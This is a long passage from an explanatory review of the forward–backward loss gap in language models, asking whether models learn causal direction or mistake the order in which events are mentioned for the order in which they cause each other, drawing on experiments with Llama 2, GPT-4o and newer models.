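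Counting the ones in the inverse overstates the difficulty for a backward model, because the model also sees the digits of x that come later in the string. In the example, the model must add four digits to predict x₄, but it can then get x₃ from x₄ + y₄. A single long sum can still slow its learning. In one of the experiments, the forward matrix had 26 ones and its inverse had 30. The forward model learned the map quickly, while the backward model spent a long time with just one digit left to learn.

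### Alice, Bob and Carol

Sparse maps explain how a gap can arise, but not why it favours forward models in every language Papadopoulos and colleagues tested. For any map that is sparse forwards, there is another that is sparse backwards. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the forward advantage comes from how people pass on language.

Alice and Bob share a language and predict it forwards, as human listeners do. Carol is an alien who knows the same language but predicts it backwards. Alice wants to teach Bob a changed version of the language by giving him examples, and she succeeds only if the change is simple for Bob. In the model, a change is simple for Bob if it alters few entries of the forward matrix. The same change usually alters more entries of the inverse, so Carol finds it harder to learn.

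In the four-digit example, if y₃ becomes x₃ instead of x₂ + x₃, only one entry of the forward matrix changes. Four entries of the inverse change, because x₃ becomes y₃ and x₄ becomes y₃ + y₄.

If speakers keep only the changes that other forward learners can pick up, the language should gradually come to suit forward prediction. People would also have reason to rearrange any kind of statement they often found easier in the opposite order.

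Papadopoulos and colleagues tested one step of this story. They trained a forward and a backward model on a 20-digit map until both had almost mastered it, flipped a few entries of the forward matrix, and trained both models for another 400 steps. A lower loss means that the model adapted better:

| Entries flipped | Forward loss | Backward loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.347 ± 0.009 | 0.353 ± 0.008 |
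| 4 | 0.354 ± 0.007 | 0.371 ± 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.367 ± 0.014 | 0.387 ± 0.013 |

The forward model did better each time, although the difference for two flips is within the reported variation.

The story remains highly speculative as an account of real languages. The experiment covers a single change to an artificial map. It doesn't include a succession of learners or data on how any language has changed. Words are not sums of binary digits, and nobody has shown that changes in a language behave like flipped matrix entries. The story also doesn't explain why the gap is over three times as large in French as in English in the main comparison, and Papadopoulos and colleagues say this variation still needs an explanation.

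If the proposal is right, the forward advantage comes from the order in which people hear and learn language, so it could arise even in sentences that have nothing to do with causes and effects.

### Is training blind to direction?

All the explanations so far rely on an asymmetry in the data. Sahasrabudhe (2025) argues in *Reversal Invariance* that training itself favours neither direction. His theorem is that a network has the same loss on a collection of texts and on its reversal, after some relabelling of tokens and positions. He concludes that forward and backward training should produce indistinguishable learning curves.

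The proof does not support that conclusion, because it reverses the causal mask along with the text. For example, in the sentence "the cat slept", a forward model predicts "slept" from "the cat". Reversing the text gives "slept cat the", and reversing the mask means each position gets information only from the positions to its right. The network therefore still predicts "slept" from "the" and "cat", which is the same task, so the loss is the same.

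Researchers who train backward models reverse the text but keep the mask. Their model predicts "the" from "slept" and "cat", which is a different task, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it is equally easy to learn. Sahasrabudhe reports no experiments and cites the nearly identical curves of Yu and colleagues. A gap of the size that others have measured could easily be too small to see in those curves.

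A backward model trained on English is equivalent to a forward model trained on reversed English. If every text were reversed, the measured gap would therefore change sign. The network is not inherently better at either direction, so the gap must depend on the data as well as on the network.

Sahasrabudhe also proposes measuring the asymmetry of language with the time-reversal divergence:

𝒜 = lim (1/n) D(P ‖ Pᴿ), as n grows

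Here P is the probability distribution of texts with n tokens, Pᴿ is the distribution of the same texts reversed, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. If 𝒜 is above zero, one can tell long stretches of text from reversed text. This is surely true of English, where "q" is usually followed by "u" and much less often preceded by it.

But a high divergence does not imply a gap in loss. Imagine endless strings of the letters A, B and C, in which each letter is followed by the next one in the cycle A, B, C, A with probability 0.9 and by the previous one with probability 0.1. The strings look very different in reverse, and 𝒜 is 1.76 nats per letter. However, a model only has to learn a small table of probabilities in either direction, and the minimum loss is 0.33 nats per letter both ways, so neither direction should be harder. Some statistical asymmetry is still necessary, because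 no systematic gap could arise if strings had exactly the same statistics in reverse.

The minimum loss is the same in both directions, but a model that reaches it has still learned this asymmetry. A forward model that has learned the cycle gives ordinary strings a much higher probability than reversed ones. Averaged over many long strings, the difference in log-probability per letter is exactly 𝒜. Sahasrabudhe is therefore mistaken in saying that ordinary training overlooks the asymmetry because the two minimums are equal.

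### The test with random strings

In the study of paired random strings described earlier, Sahasrabudhe looks instead for a difficulty with one direction that is built into transformers. Each experiment used 40,000 pairs of eight-character strings, with one, five or eight inputs sharing each output. The forward task was to predict the output, and the inverse task was to predict the input. Random strings have no grammar or meaning, so he attributes any remaining difference between the two directions to the network and its training.

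He compared GPT-2 with a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network that has no attention or causal mask and predicts all eight characters at once. The gap is the difference between the two losses after subtracting the unavoidable part. All values are in nats.

| Inputs per output | GPT-2 forward loss | GPT-2 inverse loss | Unavoidable inverse loss | GPT-2 gap | Simpler network's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
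| 1 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 3.68 | 1.61 | 1.16 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 3.65 | 2.08 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

In both tasks, GPT-2 reads the given string from left to right and then writes the other one from left to right, so the tasks differ only in how many correct answers they have.

Sahasrabudhe treats the equal losses in the one-to-one case as evidence that the data favour neither direction. But with one input per output, both tasks consist of memorising random pairs of strings, so nothing makes one harder than the other. GPT-2 was also far from mastering either task. Its loss was 3.60 nats, against a minimum of zero, while the simpler network reached about 0.5.

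The raw losses suggest a different explanation for the larger gaps. GPT-2's inverse loss hardly changes across the three cases, while its forward loss drops sharply. In the inverse task, the model always has to learn to write 40,000 different strings. In the forward task, the number falls from 40,000 to 8,000 and then to 5,000, and each string appears five and then eight times as often. We would expect an undertrained model to do better on the task with fewer strings to memorise.

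The comparison between the two networks is also uneven. Sahasrabudhe trained the simpler network for 50 passes through the data and GPT-2 for 20, with a learning rate ten times as high for the simpler network. The simpler network received the random strings as single characters, while GPT-2 received them in pieces designed for English words.

When he started from a GPT-2 model already trained on English, the gap was only 0.06 nats with five inputs per output. With eight, the inverse task's excess loss was 0.18 nats lower than the forward task's. Both versions have the same architecture and causal mask, so neither can produce the large gap on its own.

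## Does a difference in loss show that a model has learned what causes what?

It is tempting to read the forward advantage as a sign that language models learn causal direction. The argument goes like this:

1. Causes come before their effects.
2. Texts usually report events in the order in which they happened.
3. A forward model therefore predicts effects from causes, and a backward model predicts causes from effects.
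4. Effects are easier to predict from causes than causes are from effects.
5. This explains why forward models have a lower loss.
6. A forward model has therefore learned which events cause which.

Papadopoulos and colleagues do not claim this much. They mention causal models as a related theory and leave open whether one framework could cover both that theory and their own.

Causes do come before their effects, but texts often mention the effect first, as news reports do when they open with the outcome. Even in a story told in order, most tokens do not name a cause or an effect, so the small gap in loss could just as easily come from grammar as from the order of events.

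Whether effects are easier to predict than causes depends on further assumptions. Even if all the premises were true, a difference in loss would not show that a model has learned what causes what. A backward model with a slightly higher loss may still have learned nearly everything that an otherwise identical forward model has about rain and wet streets.

### Rain and the wet street

Suppose it rains on 20% of days. The street is wet on 90% of days with rain and on 10% of days without. The overall chance of a wet street is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. If we find the street wet, the chance that it has rained is 0.18 / 0.26, or 0.69. We can therefore calculate the probability of each kind of day by starting with the rain or with the street:

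| Kind of day | Rain first | Street first | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet street | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.26 × 0.692 | 0.18 |
| Rain, dry street | 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.74 × 0.027 | 0.02 |
| No rain, wet street | 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.26 × 0.308 | 0.08 |
| No rain, dry street | 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.74 × 0.973 | 0.72 |

A perfect predictor has an average total loss of 0.825 nats per day in either order. If it predicts the rain first, its loss is 0.500 nats on the rain and 0.325 on the street. If it predicts the street first, its loss is 0.573 nats on the street and 0.252 on the rain. In this example, the cause is easier to predict from the effect than the effect is from the cause, so the fourth step of the argument does not always hold.

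Now suppose someone hoses down the street every morning. The street is always wet, but it still rains on only 20% of days. Researchers write this probability as P(rain | do(wet)) = 0.2, where "do" means that someone sets the value from outside. It differs from P(rain | wet) = 0.69, the chance of rain when we merely find the street wet.

Imagine another world in which wet streets bring on rain. The street gets wet on 26% of days, and rain follows with probability 0.692 if it is wet and 0.027 if it is dry. Records of rain and wetness from the two worlds would look the same, but interventions would have different results:

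| Intervention | If rain wets the street | If wet streets bring rain |
|---|---|---|
| Wet the street | Chance of rain: 0.20 | Chance of rain: 0.69 |
| Make it rain | Chance of a wet street: 0.90 | Chance of a wet street: 0.26 |

*Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) defines X as a cause of Y if intervening to set X to different values changes the probabilities of Y. The paper shows that, under mild conditions, a model in which X causes Y and one in which Y causes X can fit the same observations equally well. A third factor may also cause both. For example, countries with more storks have more human births, probably because larger countries have more of each.

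A language model trained only on daily records of rain and wetness could not tell the two worlds apart, whichever order it predicted them in. But in ordinary text, people also write that rain makes streets wet and describe what happened when somebody turned on a hose. A model could learn causal direction from these sentences. Forward and backward models train on the same sentences, though, so this knowledge need not create a difference in loss between them.

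### When data can reveal a direction

Researchers can sometimes infer causal direction from observations if they assume that the mechanism is simple. They start from a structural causal model, which treats the effect as a function of the cause and some independent noise: E = f(C, N). This model alone does not reveal the direction, because f can be any function. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) points out that the noise could switch at random between completely different mechanisms.

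An additive noise model is stricter. It requires E = φ(C) + N, where the noise N shifts the effect in the same way whatever the cause is. For example, let C be 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and let E be C plus 0 or 1, decided by a fair coin toss. Then E has two equally likely values for each value of C.

In reverse, the uncertainty about C depends on E. If E is 1, C must be 1, and if E is 5, C must be 4. If E is 2, 3 or 4, two values of C are equally likely. No additive noise model fits in this direction, so someone who assumes that the noise is additive can conclude that C is the cause.

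The total uncertainty is still ln 8, or 2.08 nats, in both orders. The clue to the causal direction is in the shape of the distribution, which a perfect backward model would learn as well as a perfect forward one.

The method can't tell cause from effect when the relationship is a straight line and both the cause and the noise follow bell curves, because an additive noise model then fits equally well both ways. With real measurements, such as the altitude and mean temperature of weather stations, Mooij and colleagues fit a curve in each direction and choose the one whose leftover errors depend less on the input. On 100 pairs of measurements with known causes, one of the best methods was right 63% of the time, give or take 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing. They also assumed that there were no common causes, no feedback and no bias in which cases were recorded, assumptions that can't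 all be safely made about web text.

Another approach assumes that a cause and its mechanism are independent, in the sense that neither contains information about the other. In the rain example, the climate sets the chance of rain, while the street's surface and drains determine how often it gets wet. Move the same street to a town where it rains on half of all days, and only one of the three numbers we need changes if we start with the rain:

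| Starting with the rain | Old town | New town | Starting with the street | Old town | New town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(rain) | 0.20 | 0.50 | P(wet) | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| P(wet given rain) | 0.90 | 0.90 | P(rain given wet) | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| P(wet given no rain) | 0.10 | 0.10 | P(rain given dry) | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Janzing and Schölkopf expressed this independence in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, written K. Up to a constant:

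K(P(C)) + K(P(E | C)) ≤ K(P(E)) + K(P(C | E))

The chain rule concerns how well one can predict the data once the probabilities are known. It doesn't cover the lengths of the shortest programs for the probabilities themselves. A network has to learn the probabilities, so in principle a simpler causal direction could give it an advantage. This is the best argument for a causal reading of the loss gap, but *Inferring Causal Direction from Observational Data* (2020) treats the idea that the true direction is simpler as an extra assumption that the data can't establish.

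### Causal and anticausal learning

Schölkopf and colleagues use "causal learning" for predicting an effect from its cause, and "anticausal learning" for predicting a cause from its effect. Recognising handwritten digits is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image, and the system predicts the intended digit from the image.

If causes and mechanisms are independent, extra unlabelled inputs should help only with anticausal tasks. In an anticausal task such as recognising digits, unlabelled images are useful because images of the same digit tend to look alike. In a causal task, the extra inputs are further examples of the cause, which contain no information about how it produces the effect.

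Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, applied these ideas to language. They treat an original text as the cause and its translation as the effect. For six sets of translations, they trained models on growing portions of the data and measured how many bits it took to encode the rest. They encoded the original and then the translation given the original, or started with the translation. The totals are in thousands of bits:

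| Original | Translation | Original first | Translation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Spanish | 2,080 | 2,427 |
| Spanish | English | 3,403 | 3,590 |
| English | French | 524 | 590 |
| French | English | 759 | 703 |
| Spanish | French | 759 | 811 |
| French | Spanish | 721 | 761 |

Starting with the original took fewer bits in five of the six sets. The comparison resembles the one between forward and backward models, since it splits the same data in two orders and includes the bits needed for learning.

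However, some of the numbers behind these totals are implausible. Encoding the English originals in the 81,000 English–Spanish pairs supposedly took 47,000 bits, or less than one bit per sentence. Encoding the same sentences with their Spanish translations available took about fifty times as many bits, although a translation should make a sentence easier to predict.

The totals therefore consist almost entirely of the loss on one text given the other. In the rain example, this conditional loss differed between the two orders although the totals were equal, so it is weak evidence of causal direction by itself. The order with the lower conditional loss did change with the original language in two of the three language pairs. For English and French, predicting French from English gave the lower loss whichever language was the original.

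In a more controlled experiment, Jin and colleagues encrypted English with a cipher that is its own inverse, so encrypting and decrypting were the same operation. They then added noise to one of the two texts and treated that text as the effect. They scored models by how much their output overlapped with the correct text. With noise in the ciphertext, models scored 19.2 when predicting the effect and 7.8 when predicting the cause. Extra unlabelled data raised the effect score by 1.8 points and the cause score by 38.0, as the theory predicts.

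Their survey of published results found the same pattern. Unlabelled data improved performance by 0.04 points on average in 55 causal cases and by 1.70 in 50 anticausal ones. The results varied widely within each group, and the researchers warn that selective publication may have influenced them.

Even if these results are right, they concern how people produced the data. A film review counts as an effect of its author's opinion, whatever happens in the film. A Spanish translation of "The street was wet because it had rained" is an effect of the English sentence. A model could be sensitive to which version came first without representing anything about rain or streets.

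### What a limited predictor can extract

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it is the same in both directions. In the rain example, knowing about the rain reduces uncertainty about the street by 0.25 nats, and vice versa.

This assumes a perfect predictor. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead ask what a predictor from a limited set can extract. They call the set V, which might contain all networks of a certain size. The V-entropy of Y given X, written H_V(Y | X), is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in V can reach on Y when it has X. The V-information from X to Y is the improvement that X makes possible:

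I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information, which is the same in both directions. Otherwise it can differ between directions. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader who cannot decrypt it can use almost none of that information. The backward model in the prime-number experiment had a similar limitation when predicting the larger prime from the product.

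V-information therefore defines precisely what it means for prediction to be harder in one direction than the other. Xu and colleagues say that if X causes Y, it is usually easier to predict Y from X than X from Y, and that several methods for finding causes rely on this.

A causal relationship doesn't always produce a difference in loss. Even a tiny network can learn the four probabilities in the rain example, so the V-information there is 0.25 nats in both directions, although the causation runs only one way. An asymmetry can also point in the wrong direction. In the sparse maps from the previous section, each digit of y is the sum of a few digits of x. One program could choose x at random and calculate y from it, while another could choose y at random and calculate x with the denser inverse map. Both programs produce the same distribution of strings, so a forward model would have the same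 advantage on both, even though the second program calculates x from y.

A loss gap can support a conclusion about causes only if we already have reason to think that the causal direction is simpler and that the text follows it. We have little evidence for either claim in the case of ordinary prose.

### Data, learner and representation

The tempting argument runs together three claims:

- **The data are asymmetric.** Text has different statistics when reversed. The time-reversal divergence that Sahasrabudhe proposes measures this.
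- **The learner is asymmetric.** A particular network, trained in a particular way, learns these data better in one direction.
- **The model represents the asymmetry.** Something in the trained network distinguishes causes from effects and influences its answers accordingly.

A loss gap is evidence about the data and the learner together, but it is not evidence that the model represents the asymmetry between cause and effect. Evidence for that could come from testing, for example, whether the model treats hosing the street differently from finding it wet. Researchers can test this by changing the model's input text or its internal state.

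### Changing the order of the story

A good set of test texts would vary mention order and causal order independently. It would include rain and wet streets in both orders, along with events that follow one another without causation, such as a church bell and the rain, also in both orders. A model that represents causes should give the same answer about what caused what, whichever event the text mentions first.

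*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) reports a test of this kind. Placing the effect before the cause made some models significantly worse at identifying causal relationships, especially when the text only implied them.

*Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (Sagawa, 2026) compared the log-probability a language model assigns to a short text with the log-probability it assigns to the same sentences in reverse order. The texts were each four sentences long and were written by five language models. In the causal texts, one event led to the next, as when a glass slips, falls, breaks and leaves a stain. The others listed unrelated facts, such as several things a library did.

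Reversal usually reduced the probability of the causal texts more. With GPT-2, the difference was statistically significant for texts from three of the five writers, and with the larger Qwen3-4B it was significant for all five. Reversing individual tokens produced no consistent pattern, because the effect of the broken grammar outweighed all others.

*Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production* extended the comparison to all 24 orders of the four sentences and ranked the original order among them, from 0 (least favoured) to 1 (most favoured). For Sagawa's causal texts, the median rank was between 0.65 and 0.90, depending on the model and the writer, compared with 0.48 to 0.69 for the unrelated facts. The pattern also held for new texts whose causal links had been fixed in advance and checked by other language models.

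The method is sensitive to tokenization, though. The tokenizers in these models treat a word at the start of a text differently from the same word after a space, so moving the opening sentence can create tokens that would never normally occur there. Sagawa avoided this by adding a space before each text. With the space, causal order accounted for 71% to 93% of the original order's advantage in his texts, compared with 10% to 19% without it.

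The same study tested this argument more directly with two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and iLLaDA, which can fill in the same text from left to right or from right to left. If causal content produced the difference in loss between the two directions, the difference should be larger for causal texts.

The study reports how well each measure separates the two kinds of text, on a scale where 0 means no separation and 1 means every causal text scores higher. Rearranging the sentences gave values between 0.35 and 0.57, while changing the direction of filling in gave values between −0.15 and 0.05. The models clearly favoured stories told in causal order, but this preference hardly showed when the direction changed, which is the comparison most like the forward-backward loss gap. This evidence is limited because it comes from short texts and one model working both ways, rather than matched models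 trained separately for each direction.

Neither study included events that follow one another without one causing the other. A model that had only learned what usually happens next would also have a lower loss when the glass falls before it breaks.

### Changing the model's internal state

Researchers can also intervene on the network itself. In activation patching, they copy part of its internal state from one run into another and see whether the output changes. If it does, the copied state contains information that affects the output.

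*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 42 yes-or-no questions about causation that the model had answered wrongly. The researchers replaced the model's internal state at the last token with the state from another question, nearly always one with the same pattern of causes. Adding a single average change to every question was much less effective than copying individual states. It corrected only 8 of the 42 answers, which is no better than the 31% corrected by scrambled states. The paper attributes that 31% to a mild bias towards "yes". It concludes that models can encode causal direction even when their yes-or-no answers don't reflect it. On this evidence, the useful information is specific to each question, and there is no single "causal direction" setting to adjust.

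*Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) studies when records of interventions can teach a language model causal direction. In some artificial worlds, adding records of passive observations weakened the model's response to interventions. To locate the effect, the researchers ran the model with the observational records set to zero, copied activations from that run into a run that included them, and measured how much of the lost response returned. It remains unclear why the observations weakened the response. In the first 10 worlds, stronger observed correlations seemed to weaken it more, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers tested 50 worlds.

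Researchers would have to repeat such experiments on a forward model and an otherwise identical backward model to connect the results with the loss gap. If copying the same kind of state corrected causal answers equally well in both, a failure to learn causal direction would be a poor explanation for the backward model's higher loss.

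## Do models mistake the order of mention for the order of cause?

Language models have sometimes mistaken an event for a cause because a story mentioned it first, and some models released in 2026 still get the order of events wrong when a story contains a flashback. But the experiment with the most striking results may have measured how well a model recalls names rather than which event it considers the cause.

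Models could learn from ordinary text to treat the first-mentioned event as the cause. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) searched the Pile, a large public collection of training text, for 40 familiar causal relations, such as smoking and cancer. When the two terms appeared within 50 characters of each other, the cause came first 60.77% of the time.

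### A hundred numbered events

Joshi and colleagues tested whether a model can work out causes that its training text never states. They invented 100 events, named event1 to event100, and drew up a graph of which caused which. A program then wrote 40,000 short passages about them. Some sentences gave the order of two events ("event67 occurred prior to event71"), and others gave their locations or what would have happened otherwise. In the main experiments, no sentence stated outright that one event caused another.

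The researchers continued training Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on these passages. They then tested it on pairs in which one event, X, directly causes another, Y. The model had to choose between "X causes Y", "Y causes X" and no causal relation.

In the first experiment, the passages gave only the order of events, and they always named the two events in the same order. One model saw sentences like "X preceded Y" and another saw sentences like "Y followed X", which mean the same thing. The table shows how often each 7-billion-parameter model chose the correct answer, that X causes Y:

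| Training sentences | Test names X first ("X causes Y") | Test names Y first ("Y is caused by X") |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

When the test named Y first, the competing option was "X is caused by Y". The model that had learned "X preceded Y" nearly always preferred this option, although it makes the later event the cause of the earlier one. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 also followed the order of the names.

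Joshi and colleagues call this the position heuristic. It weakened when as few as 10% of the training sentences named the events in the opposite order. It was also weaker for pairs the model had seen less often. With only 4,500 training passages, the model that learned "X preceded Y" scored 52.77% and 35.18% on the two tests, a much smaller difference.

### Causal judgment or one-way recall?

To score "event1 causes event2", the researchers measured only the probability that the model assigned to the final number, 2, after "event1 causes event". This avoided penalising longer sentences, but it also made the question about causes a test of recall, in which the model never had to state a causal judgment.

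A model trained on many instances of "event1 preceded event2" will predict "event2" after "event1", almost regardless of the verb in between. It may not predict "event1" after "event2", because language models often reproduce a fact only in the order in which it appeared in training. Such a model would favour "event1 causes event2" and "event1 is caused by event2" equally, as Llama 2 did.

Two further results support the recall explanation. Joshi and colleagues replaced the causal test sentences with ones that have no causal meaning, such as "X is related to Y". The model trained with X first scored 98.14% when the order matched its training and 0.92% when it did not, so the pattern does not depend on causal language. They also ran the causal test with both orders mixed within each option. The same model then inferred that X causes Y in 23.14% of cases, less than the 33.3% expected from guessing.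 If it had concluded that X causes Y, it should have passed this test too.

The first experiment therefore shows that the model drew no usable causal conclusion from the training sentences, but it is much weaker evidence that the model mistook the order of mention for the order of cause.

A better test would name both events in a yes-or-no question, so that the model did not have to produce either name. A model that took the first-named event for the cause would say yes to "Does event1 cause event2?" and no to "Is event1 caused by event2?". A model that had only memorised which name follows which would probably answer both questions the same way, because both give the names in the order it had memorised. Researchers could also ask about consequences, such as whether event2 would still happen if somebody prevented event1.

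### From "before" to "because"

Joshi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a mix of "X preceded Y" and "Y followed X" in the training sentences, because one-way recall cannot explain a preference as easily when both orders appear.

The 7-billion-parameter model now preferred "Y does not cause X" to "Y causes X" in 76.85% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This is the right conclusion, since an effect cannot come before its cause. The published percentages fit a test set of 108 pairs, which implies a margin of error of roughly eight points. Models do not always apply this rule. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), which examines how models diagnose faults in cloud computing, has an error category for proposed causes that start after their supposed effects. In its example, a model attributes faults that began at 12:15 to a background save that began at 12:20.

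The Llama 2 models also concluded that X caused Y merely because X happened first. This is the post hoc fallacy, as in blaming the rain on a church bell that rang before it. All three sizes of Llama 2 chose "X causes Y" more often than the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the larger models chose it more often than the smaller ones.

That threshold is too low, though, because a model that correctly ruled out "Y causes X" and then guessed between the two remaining options would choose "X causes Y" half the time. A simpler test in the paper's appendix gives better evidence. When the only options were that X causes Y and that it does not, the 7-billion-parameter model chose causation in 71.29% of cases, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

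X did cause Y in every pair tested, so the model's answer was true in the invented world. Its mistake was to infer this from the order of events alone. Pairs in which one event follows another without any causal connection would be a more informative test, but the main results for models trained on event order do not include them.

One habit could produce both the correct conclusion and the fallacy. If a model treats "causes" much like "preceded", it will accept "X causes Y" and reject "Y causes X" without having learned any rule about what causes can and cannot do.

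Explicit causal statements in the training data reduced the fallacy. The researchers added sentences such as "event10 can cause event12" for some causal pairs and "event6 does not cause event8" for unrelated pairs. On causal pairs without such a statement, the model then chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y". This answer was false, because X did cause Y in these pairs. The options did not include the best answer, that the text does not show whether X causes Y.

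Other researchers have found that models identify too many causes. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this "causal hallucination" and cites work in which it was more severe in models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The trend with size was the opposite in Llama 2, but those models were much larger and the task was different.

### Why the counterfactual result is hard to read

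Counterfactual sentences, which describe what would have happened if something else had not, should be the most useful for learning causes. If Y has no other causes and would not have happened without X, then X caused Y. Yet after training on such sentences, the 7-billion-parameter model chose "X causes Y" in only 28.70% of cases, no better than guessing. When the sentences implied that X did not cause Y, it got 53.5% right, while guessing would get 50%. Larger models did better on the second task but not on the first.

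Joshi and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty inferring causes from counterfactuals. Word order may be part of the reason. Each training sentence is a question followed by its answer. In one example, the question is whether event84, which has no other causes, would still happen without event33, and the answer is "yes". All the information about causation is in that last word. A left-to-right model learns to predict the answer from the event names, but it never has to predict a name from the answer. The test then scores it on predicting a name, so a model could have learned every "yes" and "no" correctly and still fail. Asking it counterfactual questions about pairs left out of training would show whether it had learned to answer them.

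### Stories told backwards

Recall matters much less when the model has the whole text in its prompt. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, used about 2,500 short stories in which each event causes the next. Some stories present the events in causal order and others in reverse. In one reverse story, a charity fundraiser was possible because of a successful wine tasting, which was the result of an art exhibition. The causal wording is explicit, and people who had not seen the original chains reconstructed them correctly from 98% of a sample of 100 stories.

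GPT-4o was very good at identifying which event caused which when a story told events in causal order. It did much worse when the order was reversed, often taking the event mentioned earlier for the cause, and its accuracy on these stories tended to fall further as the causal chains grew longer. Asking it to write out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought) made little difference, and neither did giving it worked examples. The pattern was similar for stories built from real sentences on the web.

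The model could nevertheless find the right order. Yamin and colleagues asked it to write out the entire causal chain, then read the answers off that chain themselves. Accuracy was as high for reverse stories as for forward ones. When they gave the model both the story and the chain and asked the questions again, the improvement disappeared.

This result makes it unlikely that the model failed to understand the sentences. It seems to have had access to the right order but not to have used it. However, the extraction task has the advantage of asking for a single chain that links a given list of events, so the model only has to put them in order.

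Models also used prior knowledge as a shortcut. The researchers tested stories told in causal order that contradicted this knowledge, for example by linking streambank erosion to higher prices. In stories that a model had written around real causal relations, accuracy fell from 99.8% without such a conflict to 67.2% with one. Chain of thought raised it only to 73.1%, while answers based on the extracted causal chain were right 98.7% of the time.

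The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) asked models both "Does A cause B?" and "Is B caused by A?", which should always get the same answer. The two answers agreed markedly less often when A was actually the effect and B the cause.

### "Because", "so" and invented festivals

A reader of "Wugfest happened because Daxday took place" can tell that Daxday started first without having heard of either event. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 open models on sentences like this one. The names are invented, so the model has to rely on the connecting word.

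A model can do well on part of the test by always picking the first-named event. This shortcut is right 92.5% of the time in sentences with words such as "so" and "then", which usually introduce the later event. It is right only 56.4% of the time with words such as "because" and "after", which introduce the earlier event and can also move to the front of the sentence, as in "Because Daxday took place, Wugfest happened". A high score on "so" alone is therefore poor evidence that a model understands the word.

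Most models performed inconsistently across the two groups, although Brubaker and colleagues could not establish whether the models were using the shortcut. The main exceptions were some larger models tuned to follow instructions and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's written reasoning. That Qwen model was also the only one to score above 75% on both kinds of causal sentence in a separate task about people's preferences. The comparison is not quite even, because the Qwen model could write out its reasoning before answering, while the others had to answer immediately.

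Larger models were generally better than smaller ones with real names but not with invented ones, which suggests that their advantage came mostly from knowing more about the world. Writing habits may matter too. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) compared causal chains in English and Chinese, in forward and reverse order, and concluded that models absorb each language's typical patterns of expression.

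### Do recent reasoning models still make these errors?

Some models make this mistake, at least about the order of events. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) gave current models 360 English stories, each with a list of its events, and asked them how every pair of events was related in time. In almost a quarter of the pairs where one event came wholly before the other, the story mentioned the later event first.

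DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash performed best, followed by GPT-6-Luna, both with reasoning set to medium. DeepSeek was right in 91% to 92% of the answers it gave when the story, the list, or both presented the two events in the order they happened. When both presented the later event first, its accuracy fell to 73.9%, and GPT-6-Luna's was 71.1%. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite relied heavily on the list and scored only 37.5% and 23.2% in the two conditions where the list contradicted the true order.

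These figures cover only the answers that the researchers could read, because the models had to fill in large tables and often gave a row too many or too few entries. Sakhawat and colleagues have not yet measured how well people agree on the full set of stories. The models were also inexpensive (the complete run cost about $9), so more capable models may do better.

Models also struggle with flashbacks in video. *NEST* (2026) tested seven models on relations between events shown out of order, and five scored zero. Size did not guarantee success, since the 30-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 was one of the five.

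Extracting the order of events from a text seems to be harder for models than reasoning with it afterwards. If a model has correctly extracted that A came before B and B before C, it can infer that A came before C. Sakhawat and colleagues looked for errors in which the model had the right premises but failed to draw such a conclusion. For events at least two sentences apart, these made up only 4.4% of DeepSeek's errors and an even smaller share of the other models' errors.

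*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) supports the same conclusion for causes. When the prompt spelled out which events caused which, most models gave sensible probabilities. For example, if an effect has two possible causes and one is known to have occurred, the other becomes less likely, and most models made this adjustment more strongly than people did. Chain of thought brought the models' answers even closer to a simple causal model. So written reasoning can help when the causal structure is already clear, even though it did little for GPT-4o on stories told backwards. The GPT-4o result is now two years old, and the newer tests of flashbacks cover the timing of events rather than their causes. Repeating the reverse-story experiment with today's strongest reasoning models would answer the question more directly.

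### Time and cause inside the network

Researchers often use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal state, to look for information in that state. If the probe succeeds, the state contains the information, though the model may not use it.

Probes can detect information about time in language models. In *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), probes distinguished short from long time horizons with 98.8% to 99.5% accuracy, while control probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how neatly models arrange days, months and years along ordered lines. Models that arranged them more neatly reasoned better about time in languages with plenty of training text.

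However, a model can have such information without using it. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025), models could often date historical events but struggled to identify which of two came first. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 did about as well as guessing.

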